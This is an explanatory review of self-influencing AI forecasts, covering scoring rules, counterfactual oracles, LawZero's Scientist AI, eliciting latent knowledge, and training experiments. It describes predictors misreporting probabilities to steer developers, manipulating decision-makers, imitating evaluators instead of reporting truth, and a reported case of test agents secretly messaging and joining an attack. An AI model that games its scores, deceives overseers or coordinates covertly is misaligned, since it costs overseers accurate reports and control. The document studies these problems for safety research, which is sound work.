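A developer may respond to a bad forecast by canceling the release. Suppose it cancels any design whose forecast risk of harm is 10% or more, and a particular design would have a 30% chance of causing harm if released. A forecast below 10% leads to release and a 30% risk, while a forecast of 10% or more leads to cancellation and zero risk, so no forecast matches the risk that results from it. The proofs from 1954 don't help here, because the risk drops abruptly from 30% to zero when the forecast reaches 10%.

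Perdomo shows that a forecaster can stay calibrated by randomizing its forecasts, even when the outcome changes abruptly with the forecast. In this case it could announce 9.99% a third of the time and 10% otherwise. Out of a hundred such designs, the company would build about 33, and about ten would cause harm. Every forecast would be about 10%, and harm would follow about 10% of them, so the forecaster's record would look excellent even though a plain warning would have stopped all 33 releases.

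If the developer asked whether the agent would cause harm by a certain date, cancelling the release counts as "no harm". A forecast of 10% would score 0.98 and a forecast of 30% would score 0.82, so the predictor does best by giving the lowest probability of harm that still stops the release. If the developer instead asked whether the agent would cause harm if released, cancellation leaves the forecast unscored.

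A forecast can therefore change an outcome or prevent it from being observed at all, depending on how strongly the developer reacts. In the earlier example, the predictor reported 27.5% to encourage fixes, even though the self-consistent forecast was 20%. A developer with a limit of 25% would cancel the release after reading that number, and nobody would find out that the warning was exaggerated.

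### A separate forecast for each response

The developer could instead ask how likely harm is under each response it might make, such as releasing the agent unchanged or releasing it after a month of fixes. Boeken and colleagues show that each of these questions has exactly one right answer if the forecast affects the outcome only through the developer's response. For example, a forecast of "30% if released unchanged" does not alter the risk of that release. The condition fails if attackers also read the forecasts and target the agents that look vulnerable. The question then has to specify the attackers' response too.

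Asking about each possible response prevents the forecast from changing the outcome, but the developer will choose only one response, so the forecasts for the others will again go unscored. As Hudson points out, asking this way also brings back the predictor's incentive to steer the developer towards whichever response is easiest to predict.

If the developer doesn't always choose the response that looks best, the predictor may even gain by lying in its forecast for the response the developer takes. Suppose a full release has a 50% chance of causing harm and a restricted release has a 5% chance. If the forecast for the restricted release is below 10%, the developer decides that restrictions are unnecessary and releases the agent in full. An honest predictor therefore expects a quadratic score of 0.5. Reporting 10% for the restricted release makes the developer keep the restrictions and raises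 the predictor's expected score to 0.90. Boeken and colleagues prove that the usual scoring rules can't prevent this kind of lie for every way a developer might act on a forecast.

One of two suggested remedies applies if the developer chooses the response with the highest forecast benefit and knows that the true expected benefits of any two responses differ by more than some amount Δ. The developer can then pay the predictor the benefit the developer actually gets, plus an accuracy score worth at most Δ. The predictor would lose more by recommending a worse response than it could gain in accuracy score, so it recommends the best response and forecasts its results truthfully. This remedy requires the developer to be sure there are no near-ties.

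The other remedy is to penalize the predictor for the gap between forecast and truth, but not for the outcome's unpredictability. Nobody can observe the true probability, but two independent outcomes are enough to estimate the penalty without bias. If the forecast of harm is *p*, the penalty is:

- *p*² if neither release causes harm;
- (1 − *p*)² if both do;
- (0.5 − *p*)² − 0.25 if only one does.

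The average penalty is (*p* − *q*)². In the warning example, it is zero only at the self-consistent forecast of 20%. In the bank-run example, it is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%. The predictor therefore no longer gains by declaring a run certain, but the penalty does not determine which of the three forecasts it gives.

Independent outcomes may be hard to get. Two copies of an agent share flaws, and if they always fail together, this penalty equals the ordinary squared error and the incentive to steer the outcome returns. A catastrophe may also prevent a second trial. The method still can't score forecasts about responses the developer doesn't choose.

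### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Another approach is to score a forecast only when it can't have influenced anyone. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a version called a counterfactual oracle, where an oracle is an AI that only answers questions. After the AI answers, a random draw determines whether anyone will read the answer. Usually people do read it, but first they give the AI a reward of zero and shut it down. Occasionally the draw produces an "erasure", which means the answer stays hidden while an automated system waits for the real outcome and then scores the answer with a proper scoring rule. The AI can earn a reward only in an erasure, so it does best by giving the true probability of the outcome if nobody reads the answer.

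In the warning example, that answer is 30%, which is the risk if the developer fixes nothing. It will be wrong as soon as the developer reads it and starts fixing the agent. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask an oracle about future risks want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When an erasure hid the prediction, a company earned its baseline profit. When the public saw the prediction, the company earned 70% of its baseline plus 60% of the predicted profit. The network learned to predict the baselines almost perfectly, but its error stayed high whenever the public saw its predictions. For example, when the public saw a prediction of 6 for a company with a baseline of 6, the company earned 7.8. Only a prediction of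 10.5 would have come true for that company.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects that such answers describe the wrong world. Anyone who asks a question intends to read the answer, so the assumption that nobody will read it is false. The objection matters a great deal if the developer wants to know whether the agent will be safe enough after the fixes, but less for a first warning, when the developer needs to know what will happen if it carries on as planned.

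The counterfactual oracle keeps forecasts from affecting outcomes, but it has a more serious problem with unbuilt designs, because an erased answer can't be scored without an outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure. A developer would similarly have to release the agent without seeing the forecast. If the developer refuses, there is no outcome to score, and if it agrees, it may release a dangerous design that the forecast would have stopped, much as in the lottery that builds rejected designs.

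Erased answers can also leak if a developer that badly needs an answer asks again in different words. The new answer can then affect the outcome used to score the erased one. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, doubt that operators would show such restraint.

They also describe what could happen if OpenAI and DeepMind each asked their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle would make its forecast as if its own answer were hidden but people could read the other's. If both gave the same self-consistent forecast, people would still see that forecast when one copy was hidden, so neither oracle would have a reason to change its answer. This would bring back the newspaper's problem, where any of several forecasts could come true.

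One possible fix, based on a comment on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, is for everyone to use the same random draw so that all the answers disappear together. Two companies could probably arrange this, but including everyone who publishes forecasts would be much harder. Rubi and Johannes also consider asking about a world in which no oracles can exist. That would stop the leaks, but they don't know how to train an AI to answer such questions, and a world without oracles might be too different from the real one for the answers to be useful.

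Even without leaks, training would be slow. If erasures hide one answer in a hundred, the AI needs about 100,000 questions to get a thousand scored answers. Making the random draw after the AI answers prevents it from behaving well only on the answers that count. This doesn't guarantee that training produces an AI that optimizes only for accuracy on the current question, which the same post lists as an unsolved problem.

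Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design limits the AI to a short list of answers that people believe to be safe. This makes elaborate manipulation harder, but in the bank-run example, an AI that can choose between only two numbers can still ruin the bank.

### Reporting a range

Heitzig doesn't think forecasters should try to eliminate their influence, since people ask for forecasts to act on them. The danger is that a predictor choosing between 10% and 90% is also choosing what happens to the bank. Heitzig therefore proposes that the predictor report a set of probabilities instead of one, using a rule that leaves it nothing to choose.

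The rule builds a set of probabilities, starting with the probability of the event if the predictor gives no answer. It then adds the probability that would follow from announcing that number, and keeps adding those that would follow from announcing any part of the set, until the set stops growing. This gives the smallest set that remains correct however readers narrow it down. In a simpler version, the predictor reports the whole range between the lowest and highest values.

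Suppose readers react to a range as they would to some number inside it. The predictor reports a range of 10% to 30% if the bank has a 30% chance of a run without a forecast, and 70% to 90% if that chance is 70%. In the warning example, the range is 15% to 30%. The top is the risk if the developer does nothing, and the bottom is the risk if the developer responds to a forecast of 30%.

These ranges are informative, but they can leave out other self-consistent forecasts. Heitzig offers a variant that includes them all, but for the bank it gives a range of 10% to 90%, which is little help to anyone deciding whether to withdraw their savings. Proper scoring rules for sets are hard to design, so a developer can't easily reward a score-seeking predictor for reporting the range honestly. Heitzig intends the method for Scientist AI. The training that Bengio and colleagues propose for it never rewards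 a forecast for what happens after its release.

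## The case for never scoring a predictor on the results of its own forecasts

Payment rules and oracle designs both score a forecast against later events. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues instead propose training a predictor, Scientist AI, to match a posterior, meaning the probabilities that follow by Bayes' rule from a stated prior and a fixed body of evidence. Nothing that happens after the predictor releases a forecast can change its score in that training run.

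The earlier example of a hundred designs, half of them with a hidden flaw, shows how this works for a design that nobody builds. Of the 50 designs that failed their tests, 45 were flawed, so a design that failed has a 90% chance of being flawed. With a 2% risk for sound designs and 40% for flawed ones, its chance of causing harm is

0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 40% = 36.2%.

Anyone with the same prior and test results must reach this answer, and checking it doesn't require building the design. If a predictor outputs 5%, training can correct the predictor.

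Othman and Sandholm's proof does not apply here, because it concerns scores that depend only on the outcome of the chosen option. In the earlier example, a predictor gained by reporting 0.05 for design A instead of 0.7, because the developer then built design B and nobody scored the false report. When the target is the posterior, that report is off by 0.65 whichever design the developer builds. The developer also doesn't have to decide how to score a cancelled forecast.

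This calculation is easy because the example has only a few numbers, whereas Scientist AI's evidence would include much of what people have written. Bengio and colleagues require a training objective that is zero for the exact posterior and positive for any other set of answers, but they don't construct one. Their general idea is to penalize inconsistencies. For example, a predictor's answers are inconsistent if they give a design a 90% chance of being flawed, flawed designs a 40% chance of causing harm, and the design a 5% chance of causing harm overall.

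### From what people wrote to what is true

A predictor trained on raw text learns to imitate the people who wrote it, including when they are trying to persuade or mislead. Scientist AI therefore uses a process called contextualization, which records most text in its data as communication acts, meaning that a source made a claim at a particular time. In an example from Lu and Bengio, a company's statement that its product is safe becomes evidence that the company made the statement. Only direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs, and proven statements are recorded as facts.

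Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, imagine an internet flooded with posts claiming that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model would become more likely to repeat the claim, whereas a model trained on contextualized data would mostly learn more about the people who make it.

Whether the company's product is safe remains a latent variable, which the predictor can't observe and has to infer. A second component, the Explainer, proposes possible explanations for the evidence. Whenever a source makes a claim, the Explainer must include the claim's truth as one possible explanation. The predictor then has to give a probability to "this agent never makes a payment without approval", as well as to "the developer wrote that this agent never makes a payment without approval".

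Bengio and colleagues expect the factual version to be useful in training because one fact can explain many records. For example, if the agent makes unapproved payments, that would explain both a customer's complaint and an odd entry in a bank log. A user can then ask about the agent itself rather than about what an expert would say about it.

The paper gives requirements for contextualization but no algorithm, and it assumes the predictor will learn the intended meaning of factual statements. The predictor also can't start from an existing language model, because that model would already have learned from raw text.

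### Treating a released forecast as an intervention

If a trusted predictor publishes a 60% risk for an agent, readers may infer that the test results contain something alarming. The predictor's reasoning would be circular if it treated its own number as evidence in this way. In training, it therefore learns to treat a released forecast as an intervention, as if someone had set the number by hand, which may change what the developer does next but can't change the test results.

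The predictor answers questions of the form "if the released forecast were *q*, how likely would harm be?" In the earlier warning example, the risk starts at 30% and falls by half a percentage point for each percentage point in the released forecast, so the right answer is 25% if that forecast is 10%, and 15% if it is 30%. Each question has only one right answer, and the predictor doesn't choose *q*.

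To learn such answers, the predictor needs evidence about how people react to forecasts. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up toy situations in which forecasts influence events and adding the results to the training data. Fornasiere and colleagues call accurate answers to these questions an open problem. This is partly because, as Heitzig notes, only the forecast someone releases has an outcome. The predictor's answers about the other possible forecasts go untested, just like forecasts about rejected designs.

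Bengio and colleagues also require every future event the predictor forecasts to share its causal mechanism with some past event. If the predictor has concluded from old records that agents often look for a way around a blocked request, it has to apply that conclusion to the next agent. In one suggested construction, training first fits explanations to the past and then extends them to the future, and errors in the second step can't alter the explanations.

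### No reward for consequences

Under the design's defining rule, consequence-invariant training, developers may not reward, penalize or select a predictor because of what its released answers cause or what anyone expects them to cause. They can't keep whichever saved version turned out most accurate after release, since that version may have made its own forecasts come true. They may add the outcomes to the data for a later training run, as ordinary records. The predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers, but training doesn't reward it for bringing those effects about.

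Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a random walk, in which a marker moves one step left or right at a time. The chance of a step to the right equals the released forecast, kept between 25% and 75%, so every forecast in that range is self-consistent. If a developer scored the predictor on the results with the quadratic rule, its expected score would be 0.5 for forecasting 50% and 0.625 for forecasting 75%. The predictor would therefore score higher by making the marker more likely to move right than by keeping both directions equally likely.

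A predictor could also use its forecasts to reach a target. To bring the marker to position 10, it could forecast 75% whenever the marker was left of 10 and 25% whenever it was right of 10. All its forecasts would be accurate, and its record would be perfectly calibrated.

The formal version of consequence-invariance excludes the predictor that steers towards 10 by comparing the world with its mirror image, with left and right swapped. The prior gives no reason to favor either world, so an invariant predictor must give a step to the right at position 5 the same probability as a step to the left at −5. Its forecasts of a step to the right at the two positions must therefore add up to 100%. The predictor steering towards 10 forecasts 75% at both, which adds up to 150%.

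The paper states that the protection has limits. A predictor that always pushes the marker back towards zero still meets the condition, because its forecasts of 25% at position 5 and 75% at −5 add up to 100%. The protection's strength also depends on how many such symmetries the predictor's questions can express, which the paper doesn't analyze. And the example assumes that every possible forecast is equally likely in the prior.

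The first limit is serious for agent designs. A catastrophe and an uneventful year are not mirror images, and the prior doesn't make them equally likely, so no symmetry swaps one for the other. The argument that a predictor won't lean towards harm therefore rests mostly on the simpler rule that training never rewards it for the consequences of its forecasts.

Training could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues argue that this is very unlikely for harms that would require many coordinated errors or very large errors. Their theorem limits the probability of a dangerous predictor to the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with a similar training loss. The second is the most that training can multiply that share. If the share were one in a billion and training multiplied it by at most a thousand,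 the probability would be at most one in a million. But nobody can directly compute either number in practice.

In their illustration, a predictor screening a mental-health chatbot would have to wrongly approve 100 harmful replies to each of 100 users. If each mistake had a 1% chance and the mistakes were independent, the chance of making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. (The theorem doesn't assume independence.)

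Approving an agent design is different, because a single forecast of 5% for a design with a 36% risk could be enough to get it built. With the same illustrative figures, the chance of one wrong approval is 1%. The theorem is therefore much more reassuring about a long series of deceptive forecasts than about one bad forecast.

### A right answer for a design nobody builds

Bengio and colleagues handle missing outcomes by using statements of the form "the posterior probability of harm is below *b*". Given the prior and the evidence, such a statement is mathematically either true or false, even if nobody ever observes whether harm occurs. For a design that failed its tests in the example above, "below 10%" is false and "below 40%" is true. This also works for things nobody can observe directly, such as a person's intentions.

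A developer with a limit on risk can use a predictor's forecasts if it knows roughly how far they are from the posterior. Suppose the limit is 10% and the predictor's error is at most two percentage points. Any forecast below 8% then guarantees a posterior below 10%. More computation can reduce the error, so the developer doesn't have to wait for an outcome.

The company that rejected eighty designs had the same track record whether the true rate of harm among them was 5%, 40% or 80%. A prior and a fixed body of evidence imply a specific average probability of harm for those eighty designs, and a predictor's forecasts can be close to that average or far from it. The formalism also includes variables that represent which facts end up in the data, so the posterior can account for outcomes coming mainly from designs that passed their tests, instead of treating those designs as a fair sample.

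A determinate answer may still be very hard to find. In realistic cases nobody can calculate the exact posterior, and the paper's accuracy results cover what happens as data and computation keep increasing, not how much of either is enough.

### Choosing which forecast to release

When a forecast changes events, the predictor can only describe what would follow from each possible announcement. The surrounding code, called the Scaffold, chooses which one to make. It looks for a number *q* that satisfies

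*q* = *Q*(harm | context, do(released forecast = *q*)),

where *Q* is the predictor's answer and "do" again marks an intervention. This is the usual condition for a self-consistent forecast, but the search for it now takes place outside the predictor. In the warning example, the only solution is 20%.

In the bank-run example, 10%, 60% and 90% all satisfy the condition, so the Scaffold must choose among them by explicit criteria that people can audit. Bengio and colleagues allow it to choose the forecast with the lowest predicted chance of harm, which here is 10%. Its choice openly influences what happens to the bank, but it follows a published rule, and the predictor gets no reward for the result.

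Sometimes no forecast satisfies the condition, as in the earlier case of a design with a 30% risk and a developer that cancels at 10%. The Scaffold can then look for the smallest gap between the forecast and the risk that follows it. If it announces just under 10%, the developer releases the design and the risk is 30%, a gap of about 20 points. If it announces 10%, the developer cancels and there is no risk, a gap of 10 points, so the Scaffold announces 10%. This stops a dangerous release but conceals the 30% risk, so the developer should also ask how likely harm is if it releases the design.

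The Scaffold can also withhold a forecast. It queries the predictor for how much releasing the forecast would raise the odds of a specified harm, compared with releasing nothing, and withholds the forecast if the increase reaches a set limit. This is sensible only if withholding is the cautious option. It would be dangerous with a developer that launches whenever it receives no warning.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how to choose among several self-consistent forecasts. Fornasiere and colleagues suggested ignoring the consequences, for example by choosing the forecast that commits to the least about the future. Heitzig proposes removing the Scaffold's discretion with a fixed rule for reporting a set of probabilities, but acknowledges that the Scaffold releases a single output. Heitzig also suggests comparing the highest probability in the set with the safety threshold, so that ambiguity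 leads to caution.

Developers have no reason to be neutral about whether their agents cause harm, so an explicit preference for the safer forecast seems better for them. But someone then has to define the harm correctly. Bengio and colleagues consider this a very difficult problem and leave it unsolved.

### Right about the evidence, wrong about the world

Suppose a developer designs an agent whose copies share a permanent memory, which no earlier agent has had. If the feature is harmless, the agent has a 2% chance of causing serious harm. If the copies would use it to get around their restrictions, the chance is 40%. Nothing in the evidence shows which is true, so the posterior depends entirely on the prior:

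| Prior probability that shared memory is dangerous | Posterior probability of serious harm |
|---|---|
| 5% | 3.9% |
| 20% | 9.6% |
| 50% | 21% |

With the first prior, a predictor that reports 3.9% gives the correct posterior probability of harm. The statement "the posterior probability of harm is below 10%" is true, so training has nothing to correct. But if shared memory is dangerous, a developer with a 10% limit will build an agent that has a 40% chance of causing serious harm.

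Bengio and colleagues say that their theorems don't settle whether the data are sufficient to recognize a hazard. They measure safety relative to the posterior and exclude harm caused by honest, uncoordinated mistakes that result from too little data or computation. Their theorems also depend on the assumption that the system would keep harm within the developer's limit if its predictor matched the posterior exactly. Someone would have to check this assumption for each type of harm and each deployment.

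An incident described by Lu and Bengio shows that a new hazard can be hard to recognize. In 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on hacking challenges that each agent was supposed to attempt alone. The agents discovered that they could leave notes for each other in a service for installing software packages. About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI staff had seen some of the unauthorized messages in May but did not recognize the wider risk until July.

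Records of agents working alone would have contained little direct evidence of this danger. A good causal model might still have predicted it from familiar parts, such as agents that look for shortcuts and a service they could all write to. The posterior will be most useful if new hazards usually combine known mechanisms in new ways, and least useful if they involve mechanisms nobody has recorded.

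### The assumptions behind accuracy

Bengio and colleagues assume that at least one of the causal models the predictor considers is correct. They allow any model that someone could express in natural language, mathematics or computer code, so these probably include a correct model of even a very unusual agent. But that model may start with very little weight, because they favor a prior that gives more weight to shorter descriptions.

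If each extra bit of description halves a model's prior probability, a correct model that is 30 bits longer than a simpler rival starts out about a billion times less likely. The two would become equally probable only after 30 independent observations, each twice as likely under the correct model as under the rival. A developer may have to decide about a new agent with much less evidence.

The data must also be informative, meaning that as the dataset grows, it reveals everything about the true causal model that observable facts could reveal. But a fact counts as observable only if someone might observe it or could deduce it from other observations. If a developer never builds designs with high forecasts, nobody can observe what those designs would have done. The assumption can therefore hold even if the data never show how dangerous those designs would have been.

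Because rejected designs are never deployed, the predictor has to rely on the requirement that past and future share mechanisms. It can infer how a rejected design would behave from tests, simulations and existing agents that work in the same way. This inference is reasonable for a small change to a familiar agent, but much less reliable for shared memory, where the crucial mechanism may never have appeared before.

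The paper also assumes that, with enough training, the predictor will be close to the posterior on almost all the questions people ask. Suppose a company asks 10,000 questions a day about software patches and other routine actions, and one question a year about a new agent design. The predictor could be wrong about every new design and still fail on only one question in 3.65 million.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the predictor may be overconfident on rare questions, much as an established scientific theory can fail under untested conditions. They require that training give substantial weight to questions about harm. This should help, but practice on the harms of software patches may not teach the predictor much about the harms of shared memory.

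### Whether the predictor reports what it knows

Even if the predictor has learned enough to recognize a hazard, its answers may not reveal that knowledge. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training an AI to report its beliefs honestly, including those about things its trainers can't check.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that learns to judge whether code is correct from labels supplied by a human engineer. All the training labels are correct. The model might learn to judge the code or to predict what the engineer would say. Both strategies get perfect scores in training, and they give different answers only on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice.

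The paper proves that training can't guarantee an honest model if the training depends only on behavior and treats equally capable models as equally good. This holds even if the feedback in training is perfect, as long as the evaluator would make mistakes elsewhere. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and a model can learn to predict them, every model that performs optimally will imitate the evaluator. The theorems don't show how often a real model would become an imitator when the feedback is perfect.

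Friedl and colleagues write that their results also apply to non-agentic systems such as Scientist AI, although they cite the 2025 proposal and not the 2026 formalism. Francis Rhys Ward is an author of both the impossibility paper and the 2026 safety argument. For an agent design, the predictor could learn to forecast either whether the agent will cause harm or whether investigators will conclude that it did. The two forecasts differ if the agent hides its actions well.

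Bengio and colleagues have a partial answer. The Explainer has to write its explanations in ordinary language, and the predictor has to give each statement a probability. An auditor can therefore ask the predictor how likely it is that the agent conceals its actions. If the stated reasons don't support the predictor's conclusion, its probabilities will be inconsistent, and training will penalize the inconsistency.

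They accept that beliefs the predictor can't express in words might stay hidden. They think safety doesn't require a complete solution, because a predictor would still be dangerous only if its errors were coordinated in an improbable way. This argument is less reassuring for a developer making a single decision about one design.

The 2026 formalism allows a stronger reply. The impossibility theorem is about training that can't tell an honest model from an imitator, but the proposed objective is zero only for the exact posterior. An imitator would give the wrong answer about hidden harm, so its loss would be positive.

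But this reply works only if someone can construct the objective, and if "harm" in the posterior means actual harm rather than harm that investigators record. Past evidence may fit both meanings. Bengio and colleagues expect varied evidence to favor the intended meaning, and they want any remaining ambiguity to appear as uncertainty, which would make the Scaffold more cautious. But there may be very little evidence to separate the two meanings for a type of harm that investigators have always missed.

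### The state of the work at LawZero

LawZero, the nonprofit developing Scientist AI, released the formal argument in July 2026 in the announcement *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chipmaker NVIDIA and described it as essential to training and evaluating the system's core components at scale.

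In late November, LawZero's *Research* page listed three papers, none of which reported results from a trained Scientist AI predictor. The only experimental paper tested whether existing language models can detect disturbances to their internal activity. The list left out the 2026 safety argument, so it may also have left out other results.

Bengio and colleagues describe several experiments that could test their claims. Researchers could train many predictors from different random starting points and search for dangerous ones among those with a similar training loss. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, although finding none would not prove it. Researchers could also check whether a predictor distinguishes "this agent is safe" from "the developer says this agent is safe". Retraining an existing language model on contextualized data could provide some evidence before a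 complete Scientist AI exists.

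## Whether trained predictors exploit the gaps in scoring

The theorems about dishonest forecasts describe an expert who wants the highest expected score and knows how to get it. An AI trained with a score need not be like that. Training makes outputs that scored well more likely, which may produce a model that forecasts accurately without considering the effects of its forecasts. It may instead produce a model that uses its forecasts to steer events, depending on the training method and on whether the forecasts could affect anything during training.

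### Four routes to steering

Hudson lists four ways a model could come to influence outcomes to improve its score, even if its developers never deliberately trained it to. Consequence-invariant training, the rule that developers may not reward or select a predictor for the effects of its released answers, prevents only some of these.

| Route | Example | Does consequence-invariant training close it? |
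|---|---|---|
| Search inside the model | The model compares several possible forecasts and gives the one it expects to score best | No, but it removes any reward for steering this way |
| Selection among models | A company keeps whichever version was most accurate after release | Yes, if the developer does the selecting |
| Generalization from past data | A model learns on settled questions, then starts work where it knows its forecasts matter | Not by itself |
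| Training methods other than gradient steps | A company evolves a predictor by trial and error in live use | Yes, if the method rewards consequences |

The rule applies to developers but not to their customers. Hudson counts economic competition as a form of selection, and customers might all move to the company whose predictor has the best record, even if that record is partly the result of steering.

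Bengio and colleagues accept that a search process could arise by accident inside a predictor, but they rely on their separate argument that dangerous predictors are rare among those with a similar training loss.

The third route is the hardest to rule out by restricting rewards. A model trained only on old questions has never gained anything by influencing an outcome, so its training already follows the rule. But the goals "give the true probability" and "get the best score" lead to the same answers on every settled question, so nobody can tell from training which one the model has learned. They lead to different answers only when the model's forecasts can influence outcomes.

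### What each training method rewards

In the earlier warning example, the risk of harm is 30% minus half a percentage point for every point in the published forecast. The self-consistent forecast is 20%, but 27.5% gets the best expected quadratic score. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the training method determines which of these a predictor learns.

In the simplest method, repeated retraining, the developer publishes a forecast, observes how often harm follows, retrains the predictor to match that rate and publishes again. A second method moves the forecast in small steps, each in the direction that would have improved its score on the outcomes that occurred. Both methods treat those outcomes as fixed. A third method also accounts for how changing the forecast would change the outcomes.

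For a forecast *p*, the slopes that the two step-by-step methods follow are:

- with outcomes treated as given: 1.2 − 6*p*, which is zero at 20%;
- with the forecast's influence included: 2.2 − 8*p*, which is zero at 27.5%.

If the predictor starts at 0% and each step is a tenth of the slope, the forecasts develop as follows:

| Round | Repeated retraining | Steps with outcomes given | Steps that include influence |
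|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 12% | 22% |
| 2 | 15% | 16.8% | 26.4% |
| 3 | 22.5% | 18.7% | 27.3% |
| 4 | 18.8% | 19.5% | 27.5% |
| Long run | 20% | 20% | 27.5% |

Repeated retraining is certain to converge if each one-point change in the forecast changes the risk by less than one point. If the risk reacts more strongly, retraining can overshoot. For example, if the risk were 60% minus 1.5 points for every point in the forecast, the self-consistent forecast would be 24%, but a predictor starting at 20% would move to 30%, then 15%, then 37.5%, swinging further each time.

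Methods that treat outcomes as given can also settle on a harmful forecast. In the bank-run example, a predictor that starts at 50% and retrains repeatedly will drift down to 10%, while one that starts at 70% will drift up to 90% and probably ruin the bank, even though it isn't trained to improve its score by causing a run.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove a similar result for no-regret learning, which compares a predictor's total score with what a better-informed rival would have scored on the same outcomes. If the predictor always forecasts 27.5%, the true risk is 16.25%, and a rival who forecast 16.25% would beat it by about 0.025 per forecast. Under some technical conditions, the average shortfall goes to zero only if the average gap between forecast and true probability does too. This result requires scoring the rival on the outcomes that the predictor actually caused. If each rival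 forecast were instead scored on the outcomes that it would have caused, the predictor would have to forecast 27.5% to avoid regret.

Reinforcement learning can favor steering. The model tries out answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The usual method, the policy gradient, does this regardless of why an answer scored well. If each forecast is scored against the outcome it helped to cause, forecasts of 27.5% will score better on average than forecasts of 20%, so training will favor them. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore expect policy gradients applied in this way to produce the best-scoring forecast rather than the self-consistent one. This is the main reason for concern about language models, because developers now commonly use reinforcement learning to train them to forecast.

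### Hidden incentives in small models

Experiments on this problem go back to Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive hidden if steering would improve a learner's performance but the learner behaves as if it would not. They asked whether changing the training method could reveal such an incentive.

In one test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best honest prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number won't be random in the next round. The learner can therefore accept a worse score now to make the next round easier to predict.

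A second test uses a prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next round's reward by a full point. The researchers set the learning algorithm to count only the current reward, so it should always defect.

Ordinary training almost never revealed the incentive in either test. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the learners often sacrificed current performance for later gains, even though performance was measured the same way as before. A company that repeatedly kept the version with the best live record would create the same kind of selection pressure, which is Hudson's second route.

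Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, also failed the prisoner's dilemma test in three of five runs without any population, so selection was not the only cause. In those three runs it cooperated about 80–90% of the time. A learner that usually repeats its last move mostly sees cooperation rewarded after it has just cooperated and defection punished after it has just defected. It can therefore overvalue cooperation even when it counts only the current reward.

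Krueger and colleagues also tried moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's sacrifice benefited another. This reduced steering to nearly the ordinary level in both tests, although some small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Moving the learners did not work in a simulated news service, where recommendations changed what users liked and which users stayed. Over 20 trials there, population-based training improved accuracy faster but also changed users' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only among learners with more than 60% accuracy, so good behavior in a weak predictor may be poor evidence that a stronger one will behave well.

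These learners were tiny, and the researchers built the opportunity to steer into each test. The results show that a training method can reveal an incentive, but they don't measure how often this happens in practice. The tests are also hard to apply to a finished language model, which might cooperate with its future self only because it is imitating a strategic person from its training text.

### Hudson's experiments with forecasts that guide a choice

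Hudson's experiments more closely resemble a developer choosing between designs. A simulated decision-maker chooses among eight actions, each of which can lead to any of eight outcomes. Eight other variables describe the situation, and a randomly generated neural network sets the true probabilities of the outcomes. A model forecasts the outcome of every action. The decision-maker usually picks the action with the best forecast but gives each of the others some chance of being picked. The model's score depends only on its forecast for the action taken.

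Hudson compared three kinds of training. The baseline optimized the model's own score, including the effect of its forecasts on the decision. The other two used zero-sum competition, in which a predictor's reward is its own score minus its rival's. In one, the rival was an identical copy. In the other, the two predictors came from the same model but gave different forecasts because training randomly switched off parts of the network.

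The baseline model became the most accurate about the actions taken, because it steered the decision-maker towards predictable ones. Its accuracy across all eight actions improved at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's benefit leveled off earlier and at a lower level than under competition. Both competitive versions kept improving on all these measures.

The errors also reinforced themselves. The worse the model's forecast for an action, the more its score gained from steering the decision-maker away from that action, and the weaker the training incentive to correct the forecast. A developer using such a predictor would get the worst forecasts for the designs it rejected, and nobody would notice the errors.

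A second experiment started with models that had already learned to manipulate the decision. Hudson tried to remove this behavior by switching to each kind of competition, or by continuing ordinary training without counting the forecast's effect on the decision. Competition against an identical copy worked about as well as not counting that effect, as expected, since the two produce nearly the same training signal. Competition between differing forecasts reduced manipulation faster and further, and benefited the decision-maker most. Hudson suspects this was because the decision-maker tried a wider range of actions. The main findings held up when Hudson changed the scoring rule, used more than two predictors or first trained the models on historical data.

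The experiments are good evidence that competition can prevent or remove manipulation when training rewards manipulation. They provide almost no evidence about whether ordinary training would create manipulation, because Hudson built the reward for influence into the baseline.

Hudson's decision-maker also makes manipulation easier to learn. Because it chooses partly at random, even a small change in a forecast slightly changes the odds of each choice, so training can find the manipulation in small steps. If a developer always builds the better-looking design, a lie gains nothing unless it changes which design looks better. In the earlier example with designs A and B, where the honest forecasts are 70% and 10%, the predictor has to understate A's safety by more than 60 points. Between designs C and D, which are 90% and 88% safe, just over two points are enough. If reinforcement learning does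 find this kind of lie, it will most likely be in close decisions.

### Language models trained on settled questions

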